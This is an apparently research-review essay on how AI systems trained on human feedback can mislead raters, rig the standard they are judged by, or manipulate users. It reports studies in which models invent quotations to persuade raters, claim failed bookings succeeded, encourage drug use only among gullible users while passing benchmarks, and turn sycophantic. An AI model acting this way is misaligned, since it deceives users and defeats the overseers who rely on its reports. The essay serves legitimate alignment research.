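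Making a system short-sighted may not close off this route. Krueger and colleagues tested the idea with a simple game in which cooperating lowers a learner's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 a round, and one that never does averages −0.5, but a learner that cares only about the current round should never cooperate. Simple short-sighted learners behaved as expected. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many such learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Many of the resulting learners cooperated. None of them looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate scored better, so the outer loop copied them.

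Even without an outer loop, a standard Q-learning algorithm set to ignore future rewards kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to receive the bonus while cooperating and credits it to the current move instead of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and affected which kinds of reader came back. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, readers' interests shifted further and faster, and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra shift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built these effects into the simulation, it is not evidence of how easily real readers change, but it does show that a developer can increase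 the pressure to change an audience without altering the score.

A company that trains several versions of its health assistant and keeps the one with the best ratings over three months is running a crude outer loop of this kind. The score itself can also include later judgments. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose each video for its predicted effect on watch time over the whole session. They show that a system can look only one choice ahead and still converge on the far-sighted optimum, if it predicts a long-term measure, is repeatedly retrained on the results, and makes good enough predictions. An assistant scored on how satisfied raters feel at the end of a shift could have the same problem.

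### Choosing whom to ask

So far the evaluator has been fixed, and the system has influenced that evaluator's mind or evidence. A system that can decide whom to consult may also be able to choose the standard it is judged by. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns what to aim for while it acts. Asking for guidance is one of the agent's actions, and the agent may prefer some answers to others.

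In their formal account, a *history* $h$ is a complete sequence of the agent's actions and the observations that followed them. A *reward function* $R$ gives every complete history a number. A *learning process* $\rho$ is anything that supplies the probabilities

$$P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

that is, how likely each reward function is to be the one that applies, given the history. This is a very broad definition. "Do what the doctor said" is a learning process, but so is "do whatever you have written on this piece of paper".

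In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and that parent's answer is final. Becoming a banker is easy and earns 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor is hard and earns 1 under the doctor reward function.

Now suppose instead that the health assistant can ask one of two specialists, Dr Moss (the mother) or Dr Field (the father), what would count as success for a patient. The specialist may say "relieve his symptoms", which the assistant can do easily for a score of 10, or "lower his risk of a heart attack", which is hard and earns 1. The reply becomes the standard. What the assistant gains by choosing depends on what it believes the two would say:

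| What the specialists would say | Expected score if it asks Dr Moss | Expected score if it asks Dr Field | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either reply equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each replies independently, with either reply equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Dr Moss always says symptoms, Dr Field always says risk | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

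When the specialists agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. Let $\mu$ be a possible world, including what each specialist would say in it, and let $\xi$ be the agent's initial beliefs about which world it is in. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions in each world, whatever the agent does, such that

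$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The agent's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they have no effect on the standard that holds there.

No such rule exists when the specialists reply independently. In one possible world, Dr Moss would say "symptoms" and Dr Field would say "risk". If the assistant asks Dr Moss and hears "symptoms", it becomes certain of the symptoms standard while this world is still possible, so the rule would have to assign symptoms to this world with certainty. If the assistant asks Dr Field and hears "risk", the rule would have to assign risk for the same reason, but it can't assign both with certainty. The standard in this world depends on which specialist the assistant asks.

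The assistant has no reason to prefer either specialist, though, because it can't predict which way its choice will push. Armstrong and colleagues call a process *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Write $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ for the average after history $h$. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

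is the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and from any later point. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an online post introducing the paper, relates this to a principle about evidence: before looking, you can't expect a look to move your beliefs in a particular direction. If you could, you should have moved them already.

A little knowledge of the specialists' habits is enough to remove this protection and make the process riggable. If the assistant discovered that Dr Moss says "symptoms" 60% of the time and Dr Field 40%, asking Dr Moss would be worth 6.4 and asking Dr Field 4.6.

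When the assistant knows both replies in advance, it picks its standard by choosing whom to ask, even if that loses points. Suppose that asking Dr Moss loses one point whichever standard applies. The assistant still asks her, because it then scores 9 rather than 1, although asking Dr Field would have been better by either standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would produce this kind of waste.

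They also trained simple agents on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor", but the agent's standard remained an even mixture of the two careers as long as it asked neither. It learned to avoid both parents and take the money, for an expected score of 4.9. By the doctor standard, which either parent would have given it, it scored −0.1. A health assistant in the same position would learn not to consult specialists it expects to be strict.

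Making the system more careful about its sources does not necessarily help. The online post imagines an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and obeying the answer is a proper learning process, even though it is not a sensible one. The process stops being proper if the AI instead tries to work out which guard is truthful and obeys that guard only once certain. If it suspects that the truthful guard will say "cake" and would find death easier to deliver, it can put off becoming certain, or force the guard to change the answer.

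### When the average stays the same

In an unriggable process, an agent cannot change the expected standard, but it can still cause the wrong standard to be applied in each case. In the chess example of Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally receives a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it makes the swap. But the agent will make the swap, because it then earns its point by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

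Suppose half of an assistant's patients have high blood pressure and half have low, and the assistant can swap the two groups' marking schemes before it meets any patients. After a swap, it would earn points for raising blood pressure that is already high. An auditor who counted how often each scheme was used would find nothing odd, because each would still apply to half of the patients.

A theorem establishes that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. This second process may be defined over a larger set of possible worlds. The same behaviour is optimal under both.

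This offers limited reassurance, because the matching process may use standards that nobody would choose. In one such process for the two independent specialists, if both would say "symptoms", the standard is one and a half times the symptoms function minus half the risk function, so the assistant loses points for lowering the man's risk of a heart attack. If the specialists would disagree, the standard is an equal mixture of the two functions. Averaged over the worlds that remain possible after Dr Moss says "symptoms", these standards give exactly the symptoms function. The assistant's standard now depends only on facts about the world, but it depends on them in a way that makes no medical sense.

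A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a more basic objection. Suppose developers fix the reward function in advance as how much the human teacher smiles. The process passes both tests because nothing the agent does can change which reward function applies, but the agent would still gain by drugging the teacher to make them smile.

A target based on a rater's approval can also satisfy the definitions. If the fixed reward function is "the score the rater gives", the standard never changes, but the system can still raise its score by persuading the rater. If developers instead treat the rater's verdict as evidence of which reward function is right, a persuasive output changes what the system "learns", and developers can use the definitions to detect the problem. For a health target, the system must be unable to choose the standard, and the score must depend on the man's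 body, not on somebody's reaction to the advice.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for developers who want to correct their raters' mistakes, since the system might also influence any channel for corrections. They propose tying the standard to what an evaluator would have said if the agent had followed some default policy.

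### When the person judging changes

Carroll and colleagues put the changing mind itself into the model. In their dynamic-reward model, an action affects the world and the person together:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The transition function gives the probability that the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$ and the person to state of mind $\theta_{t+1}$, given their previous states and the system's action. Each state of mind $\theta$ has a reward function $R_\theta$, which also applies to events that happen while the person is in a different state of mind. Bob, before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, can therefore disapprove of what the system would show him afterwards.

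Under one definition, a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of how $\theta$ develops, compared with the system doing nothing. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses a narrower notion, the *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has over a variable if it can affect that variable through its decision and would benefit from controlling it. A system that changes people as a side effect of an unrelated aim influences them under the first definition but has no instrumental control incentive to do so.

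A system that optimises further ahead can use slower kinds of influence and has more time to make up the initial loss, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple setting with one irreversible change of mind, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile for the system if the person's average score afterwards would be higher than the best available without it. But a longer horizon can also discourage influence, because the system takes later losses into account. A recommender that looks one step ahead serves clickbait because it earns more attention today, while one that looks further may not, because clickbait disillusions readers later. No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

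The paper's eight notions of alignment differ in whose judgment counts. One of its test cases, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would hate life as a poet.

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It converts Bob to conspiracy theories |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, looking back | It converts Bob even if it can act only once |
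| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It reinforces unhealthy thinking that Charlie might have outgrown, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | It can't aim for anything better than that development, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often the system may do little or nothing |
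| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | It serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one state of mind, chosen as authoritative | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | That of every state of mind the person could reach | Often the system may do nothing |

Under ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability), a policy qualifies if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction and no other policy is better for one version without being worse for another. The two versions of Bob disagree so strongly that only inaction qualifies. *Constructive Alignment* predicts the same result in many real situations.

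The eight notions fail for related reasons. If the system can influence the judgment that defines its target, it may gain by doing so. If developers freeze that judgment, they also preserve its mistakes. If they forbid influence or let every version of the person object, they rule out much of what teachers and therapists are meant to do. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that personalisation doesn't solve the problem, because an assistant that targets its current estimate of a user's preferences still fails to account for how the user changes.

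Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better formula would solve this. They describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she is energised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even for the times when she is tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of the conspiracy theories, but no rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

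### From users to evaluators

Carroll and colleagues built their model with users in mind, and only part of it applies to evaluators of an objective target. They note that when feedback comes from a third party, the system has direct incentives to influence the annotator, but they leave the details to future work. What follows is therefore an inference from their model.

The same formalism applies to raters if $\theta$ stands for a rater's state of mind instead of a user's. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF for language models resembles their final-reward notion, if each word counts as a step. The annotator forms an opinion while reading and judges the answer from the state of mind it has produced, which is persuasion in the terms used here. The comparison with final reward assumes that the annotator returns to the same starting state before each new answer. If raters don't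 reset, and later scores count, the system can also gain by changing their standards, and the analysis of horizons applies to them as it does to Bob.

The dilemma about whose judgment should count applies much less here, because two versions of a rater who disagree about chest pain disagree about a matter of fact. The developer can therefore use the privileged-reward notion by giving authority to the rater's best-informed state, without choosing between two people's values. Carroll and colleagues suggest something close to this, which is to evaluate events as the person would under correct beliefs. The developer may have difficulty finding the best-informed state, or a rater who is in it, but that difficulty concerns evidence rather than values.

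Some of the cautious notions also lose their appeal. ParetoUD gives every version of Bob a veto because the result would affect each of them. The man's treatment doesn't affect a misled rater, so giving that rater a veto would protect only the mistake. Forbidding all influence would also prevent raters from learning any cardiology from a good answer. If the best medical advice makes raters dislike the assistant, nobody is in Derek's position.

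*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that some participants relied on fewer features of each moral scenario in later sessions. They might have stopped thinking about all the information, or they might have worked out what mattered to them. The paper argues that an AI system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. If raters of medical advice started to use fewer criteria, a company could compare their early and late ratings with patients' outcomes. This check works only for benefits that appear in an independent record. For a good like self-worth, the company would still have to decide whether to believe the person's earlier or later judgment.

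## Have systems trained on human judgments learned to mislead raters?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using an early form of RLHF, in which a person chose which of two short video clips came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that about 900 choices were enough to teach a robot to do a backflip. It also describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on screen.

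The evaluator's mistake was understandable because a flat picture gives little sense of depth. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The trick didn't require planning, since training began with random movements and one of them could have ended in the right spot by chance. But this is one anecdote, with no count of how often it happened, and the developers could see the fault. Raters who read long arguments or computer programs have no comparable cue to help them spot faults.

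### Timed raters, before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people on harder material. They measured how often a language model was right and how often raters approved of its work, both before and after training the model on a stand-in for human judgment. If approval rises but correctness doesn't, the extra approval is mistaken.

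The study used two tasks. In the reading task, the model was given a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the question, the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 raters came from the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students.

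In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering each had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. No rater judged the same question twice or knew whether an output came from before or after training.

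None of these raters' verdicts went into the training, which used three automatic rewards instead:

- For reading, a *task-specific* reward model learned from people's verdicts on earlier arguments of the same kind.
- A *general* reward model, also for reading, learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers.
- For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest of the available tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this imitated what they did. It correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as raters correlated with one another (0.63).

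Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval and error both rose.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

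The last row is the false positive rate, which rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong on these questions more often than random guessing would have been.

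Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters don't explain the results either. The evidence from programmers is weaker because there were only ten of them (p = 0.049). They spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they consistently argued one side and supported it with invented quotations and statistics that raters found convincing. The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed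 the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

A detector based on a model's internal activity identified the misleading programs only slightly better than chance. Nearly the same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The two tasks have different standards of correctness. For the reading task, three to five people set the correct answers after reading the passages without a time limit. The experiment therefore compares hurried readers with unhurried ones, whose answers are only a reference judgment. People also wrote the programming tests, an average of 34 per problem, but a computer runs them, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing a program looks. This makes programming closer to an objective target than reading.

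### Outputs that are hard to check for other reasons

Raters can get worse at judging a model's work even if its training never rewarded their approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell right from wrong at the start of training, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. The model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its text became largely unintelligible.

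For comparison, Wen and colleagues also retrained the models on correctness alone, rewarding them for the right answer or for passing every test. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness increased, approval rose slightly or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs grew much less than under the imitation rewards. On the reading task, this model's arguments were so unpersuasive that raters often marked themselves as unsure. The comparison suggests that most of the extra error came from what the training rewarded rather than from training as such.

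Kirchner and colleagues also explicitly rewarded persuasion. They gave one model two roles and had a much smaller model judge its solutions. The model was rewarded for getting the judge to accept correct solutions in the "helpful" role and incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. They repeated this over several rounds, each time retraining the judge on the model's solutions.

Human contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions from round to round and worse at judging the sneaky ones, although no human had scored anything during training. The result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study that the paper describes as potentially flawed. If it holds up, arguments that fool a small model also tend to fool people, and a policy trained only against a reward model could learn to mislead human raters. The result for helpful solutions is encouraging because the model was also rewarded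 for convincing the judge in that case, but only when its answer was right.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the reading experiment and found that a trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The released model from before the reward training already answered B in 88.5% of cases. They found two causes of this behavior in the code.

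The first was in the reward model, which received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check arguments against the text and could only reward ones that sounded right.

The second was in the policy's input. The code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the shortened story still settled the answer, and for about 86–88% of the examples it did not. A model that always answers B will be right about half the time. The rest of the time, it has to defend a false answer about a story it has mostly not seen, and because the scorer hasn't seen the story either, there is no penalty for inventing a quotation.

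Wen and colleagues presented their effect as an unintended result of standard practice. An appendix table lists the training inputs without the story, but their paper doesn't discuss the omission or the shortened stories. Chandna and colleagues argue that a company would treat both as serious bugs.

They then reran the reading task with the general reward model and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in their reproduction of the original. (A training curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%.)

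This is good evidence that the original setup was unusually prone to reward hacking, but it doesn't show which change removed the problem. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-story and truncation faults back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. Those two faults alone were therefore not enough to produce it. Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking more narrowly than Wen and colleagues, who looked for approval rising out of proportion to correctness. That can happen while accuracy stays flat.

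Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how raters would have judged the corrected model's answers. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point figure, though they see no reason it would not have the same fault. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might push a model towards dense, unreadable code, but they did not train a corrected version. A single run of the reading task took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a university's computing budget.

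The lack of a human study matters because accuracy and persuasiveness can rise together. Suppose the corrected model's wrong answers became as convincing as those in the original experiment, where raters accepted 46.7% of them before training and 70.2% after. Before training, 51 answers in 100 are wrong, and raters would accept about 24 of them. After training, 28 are wrong, and raters would accept about 20. A user would be slightly less likely to receive an error that had passed a rater, even though each remaining error would be much harder to catch. The corrected run is compatible with both this outcome and one in which raters caught errors as easily as before.

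The original authors reply that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. They argue that people with a few minutes can't check a long article, and that judges in an earlier study of AI debate hadn't seen the whole text either. They add that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the debate study had other help working out which side was right.

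The reply has some force. The rater who assesses advice to the man with the tight chest can't see his arteries, just as the reward model didn't have the story. But the raters in the reading experiment had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The system also had to choose A or B, whereas a health assistant can say that a message doesn't settle the matter and send the man to a doctor. The reading experiment is best understood as a test of what happens when neither the system nor its scorer can tell what is true and the system isn't allowed to say so. Its numbers are a poor guide to cases where both the raters and the system have the relevant facts.

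### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues don't doubt that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll, who led the earlier work on changing preferences, had also helped to demonstrate this incentive in a different setting. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

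In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to mark the chatbot down for admitting the error. After training, it told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. The same incentive would lead a health assistant to leave a failed database search out of its answer. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later rated the chatbot more highly if they had tried it and enjoyed it, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. When users raised political topics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

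The remaining setting resembled therapy. Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users independent-minded and a few gullible, and the chatbot received background information that showed which kind each user was. Even when only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging behavior such as drug use, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else proper advice.

An auditor who sampled ordinary conversations would probably miss this, and standard tests didn't catch it either. The chatbot trained with 2% gullible users scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxic language and for *sycophancy*, meaning agreement with users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The researchers also let one version write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so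 a developer who trusted the reasoning would have concluded that the chatbot was pursuing the user's well-being.

The researchers tried adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's benchmark scores. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter was less able to detect.

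The experiment is limited evidence about real people, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. It shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such weaknesses when they exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result makes the exact share of exploitable users less important, because a small minority is enough for a model to learn this behavior.

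On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

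The checks before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The training signal and one of the main release checks shared a weakness, because both measured whether users were pleased.

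OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account written just after the withdrawal, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. Long-term satisfaction is still an attitude-based target, although using it may well produce a less fawning assistant, because users can tire of flattery.

OpenAI never isolated the thumbs data as the cause. It had combined several changes, including one to how the model remembers users, and its account is an early assessment. The account also doesn't explain what the primary reward signal consists of, so the episode doesn't show that paid raters resisted flattery while users rewarded it.

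### What a system can know about a paid rater

Williams and colleagues point to a large difference between users and paid annotators. A chatbot trained on its own users' feedback has access to their messages and sometimes their history, so it can adapt to the person who will score it. A model trained on annotators' judgments usually has no information about the particular annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

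Some invented figures show how much protection this gives. Suppose a flattering answer gains half a point from the 2% of people who fall for it and loses a tenth of a point with everyone else. A system that can't tell them apart would lose by using it:

$$0.02 \times 0.5 - 0.98 \times 0.1 = -0.088$$

A system that can recognise the 2% uses the answer only on them and gains 0.01 on average. Anonymity therefore removes the reward for tricks that work on a few raters and annoy the rest. It doesn't remove the reward for tricks that work on most raters, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic. Anonymity also fails when annotators chat with the model before scoring it, as they have in some projects, because their messages reveal who they are.

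Agreement with the user may be one of those shared weaknesses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small preference for agreement among raters becomes a large one in the trained model. The reward model learns the preference, and training then multiplies it. Take the simplest case, in which the reward model gives every answer that agrees with a user's false belief the same lead, $\Delta$, over every answer that corrects it. If the untrained model agrees in a share $p$ of its answers, their formula for the trained model implies a new share of

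$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. With $p = 0.2$ and a one-point lead, agreement rises to about 40% at $\beta = 1$ and 83% at $\beta = 3$. The raters' bias is the same in both cases. If the untrained model never agrees with the false belief, $p$ is zero and training has nothing to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As they sampled more answers and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest, which were the majority. Overall, though, a model fully trained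 with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

This experiment scores reward models, not people, but it is relevant to choosing between users and paid raters. A rater may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder to the user or because the rater shares the user's mistake, which is more likely if the rater wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on the question-writer's own ratings produces more sycophancy than training on a separate rater's, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, paid raters have an advantage over users even when neither group is anonymous.

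Several other studies from 2026 showed people AI outputs, but they address different questions. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, which covers training with written reward criteria, non-expert annotators who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%. The study didn't separately measure whether that preference was deserved, so the trained model could have been better or just more persuasive.

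To see whether model judges could be trusted, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) had people check 200 answers to factual questions from before and after training. No judge accepted an answer that the people had rejected. The paper used the human verdicts as the standard for testing the judges. Both the people and the judges had the right answer to compare against, which raters of medical advice usually don't.

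*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) comes closest to a rater's situation. Participants discussed questions with an AI assistant that argued for either a true or a false answer. When they received no feedback on their performance, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% if it was false, so people seem to be able to tell the difference somewhat. The study doesn't compare a model before and after training, so it shows how much a model could gain by being persuasive, but not whether training leads models to exploit this.

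For paid raters, the best direct evidence is still Wen and colleagues' programming result. The raters were real people, a computer determined which programs worked, and a model trained on full correctness misled raters much less. Chandna and colleagues found truncated inputs in this task too, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two easy tests chosen to resemble what raters do, and didn't include any human judgments. The result therefore supports the claim that training against a shallow check produces work that gets past people who check just as shallowly.

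The reading figures support a weaker conclusion. They make it plausible that raters who lack the facts will reward confident fabrications, but the 24-point rise is not a reliable estimate of what happens in a company's ordinary training. None of these experiments measured that rise when paid raters' own judgments trained the model and both the raters and the model had the relevant material. The clearest cases of systems learning to please people at the expense of those people's interests come from training on user feedback, where the system has information about the person it has to please.

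## Do experts and written criteria remove the rater's attitudes from the score?

Wen and colleagues tested freelancers and students who had only minutes to judge each answer. A company with a health target could instead hire doctors and ask them to write down what a good answer contains, rather than which answer they prefer. Medical training should make raters' beliefs about what helps patients more accurate, and specific criteria should reduce how much their liking for the text affects the score.

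### How far physicians agree

OpenAI used both experts and written criteria in HealthBench, its 2025 test of 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion adds points for desirable content or subtracts them for undesirable content. An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets.

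To check that model, OpenAI also had physicians apply 34 of the criteria, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgments, and two graders who each marked criteria as met at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed clearly more often than chance would predict. On emergency referrals, the issue in the case of the man with the tight chest, they disagreed 25.8% of the time.

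Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A company therefore couldn't fix the disagreement by removing harsh graders, and an AI system would gain little by driving them away.

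Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. Part of that pattern is built into the measure, because the researchers estimated a reply's quality from the same votes. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, but genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Two doctors grading the advice to the man on the stairs might disagree because they imagine different medical histories for him, and telling them more about him would then help. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

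GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians roughly as well as they agree with one another. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 between the model and physicians. Macro-F1 is an agreement score that gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight and equals 1 when every verdict matches. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples, the model scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another. By this measure the model is a fair substitute for one more physician. But a model that reproduces a mistake physicians share will also score well, and agreement on a fixed set of replies doesn't show whether the model would still agree with physicians about replies from a system trained to score well with it.

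Agreement also depends on what the doctors have to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked short answers to exam-style questions using a reference answer. Their agreement on correctness was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the questions' difficulty was only 0.21 on a similar scale. The physicians could decline to judge an answer outside their expertise, and they did so more often on questions they found hard. Seven of the nine model judges in the study almost never declined. Four of the five models that marked their own answers gave them higher marks than judges from other model families did.

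### Are experts harder to mislead?

Experts catch more errors than lay raters. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowd workers rated short answers with several major factual errors as almost as accurate as short correct ones. Experts identified factual errors well, though not perfectly. But when judging which answer was more helpful, experts preferred long answers more strongly than crowd workers did. The longer answers may have been more helpful, but a policy trained on those experts' ratings would still learn to write longer answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowd workers' annotations with the researchers' own and found that the crowd workers missed more factual errors when the text was more assertive.

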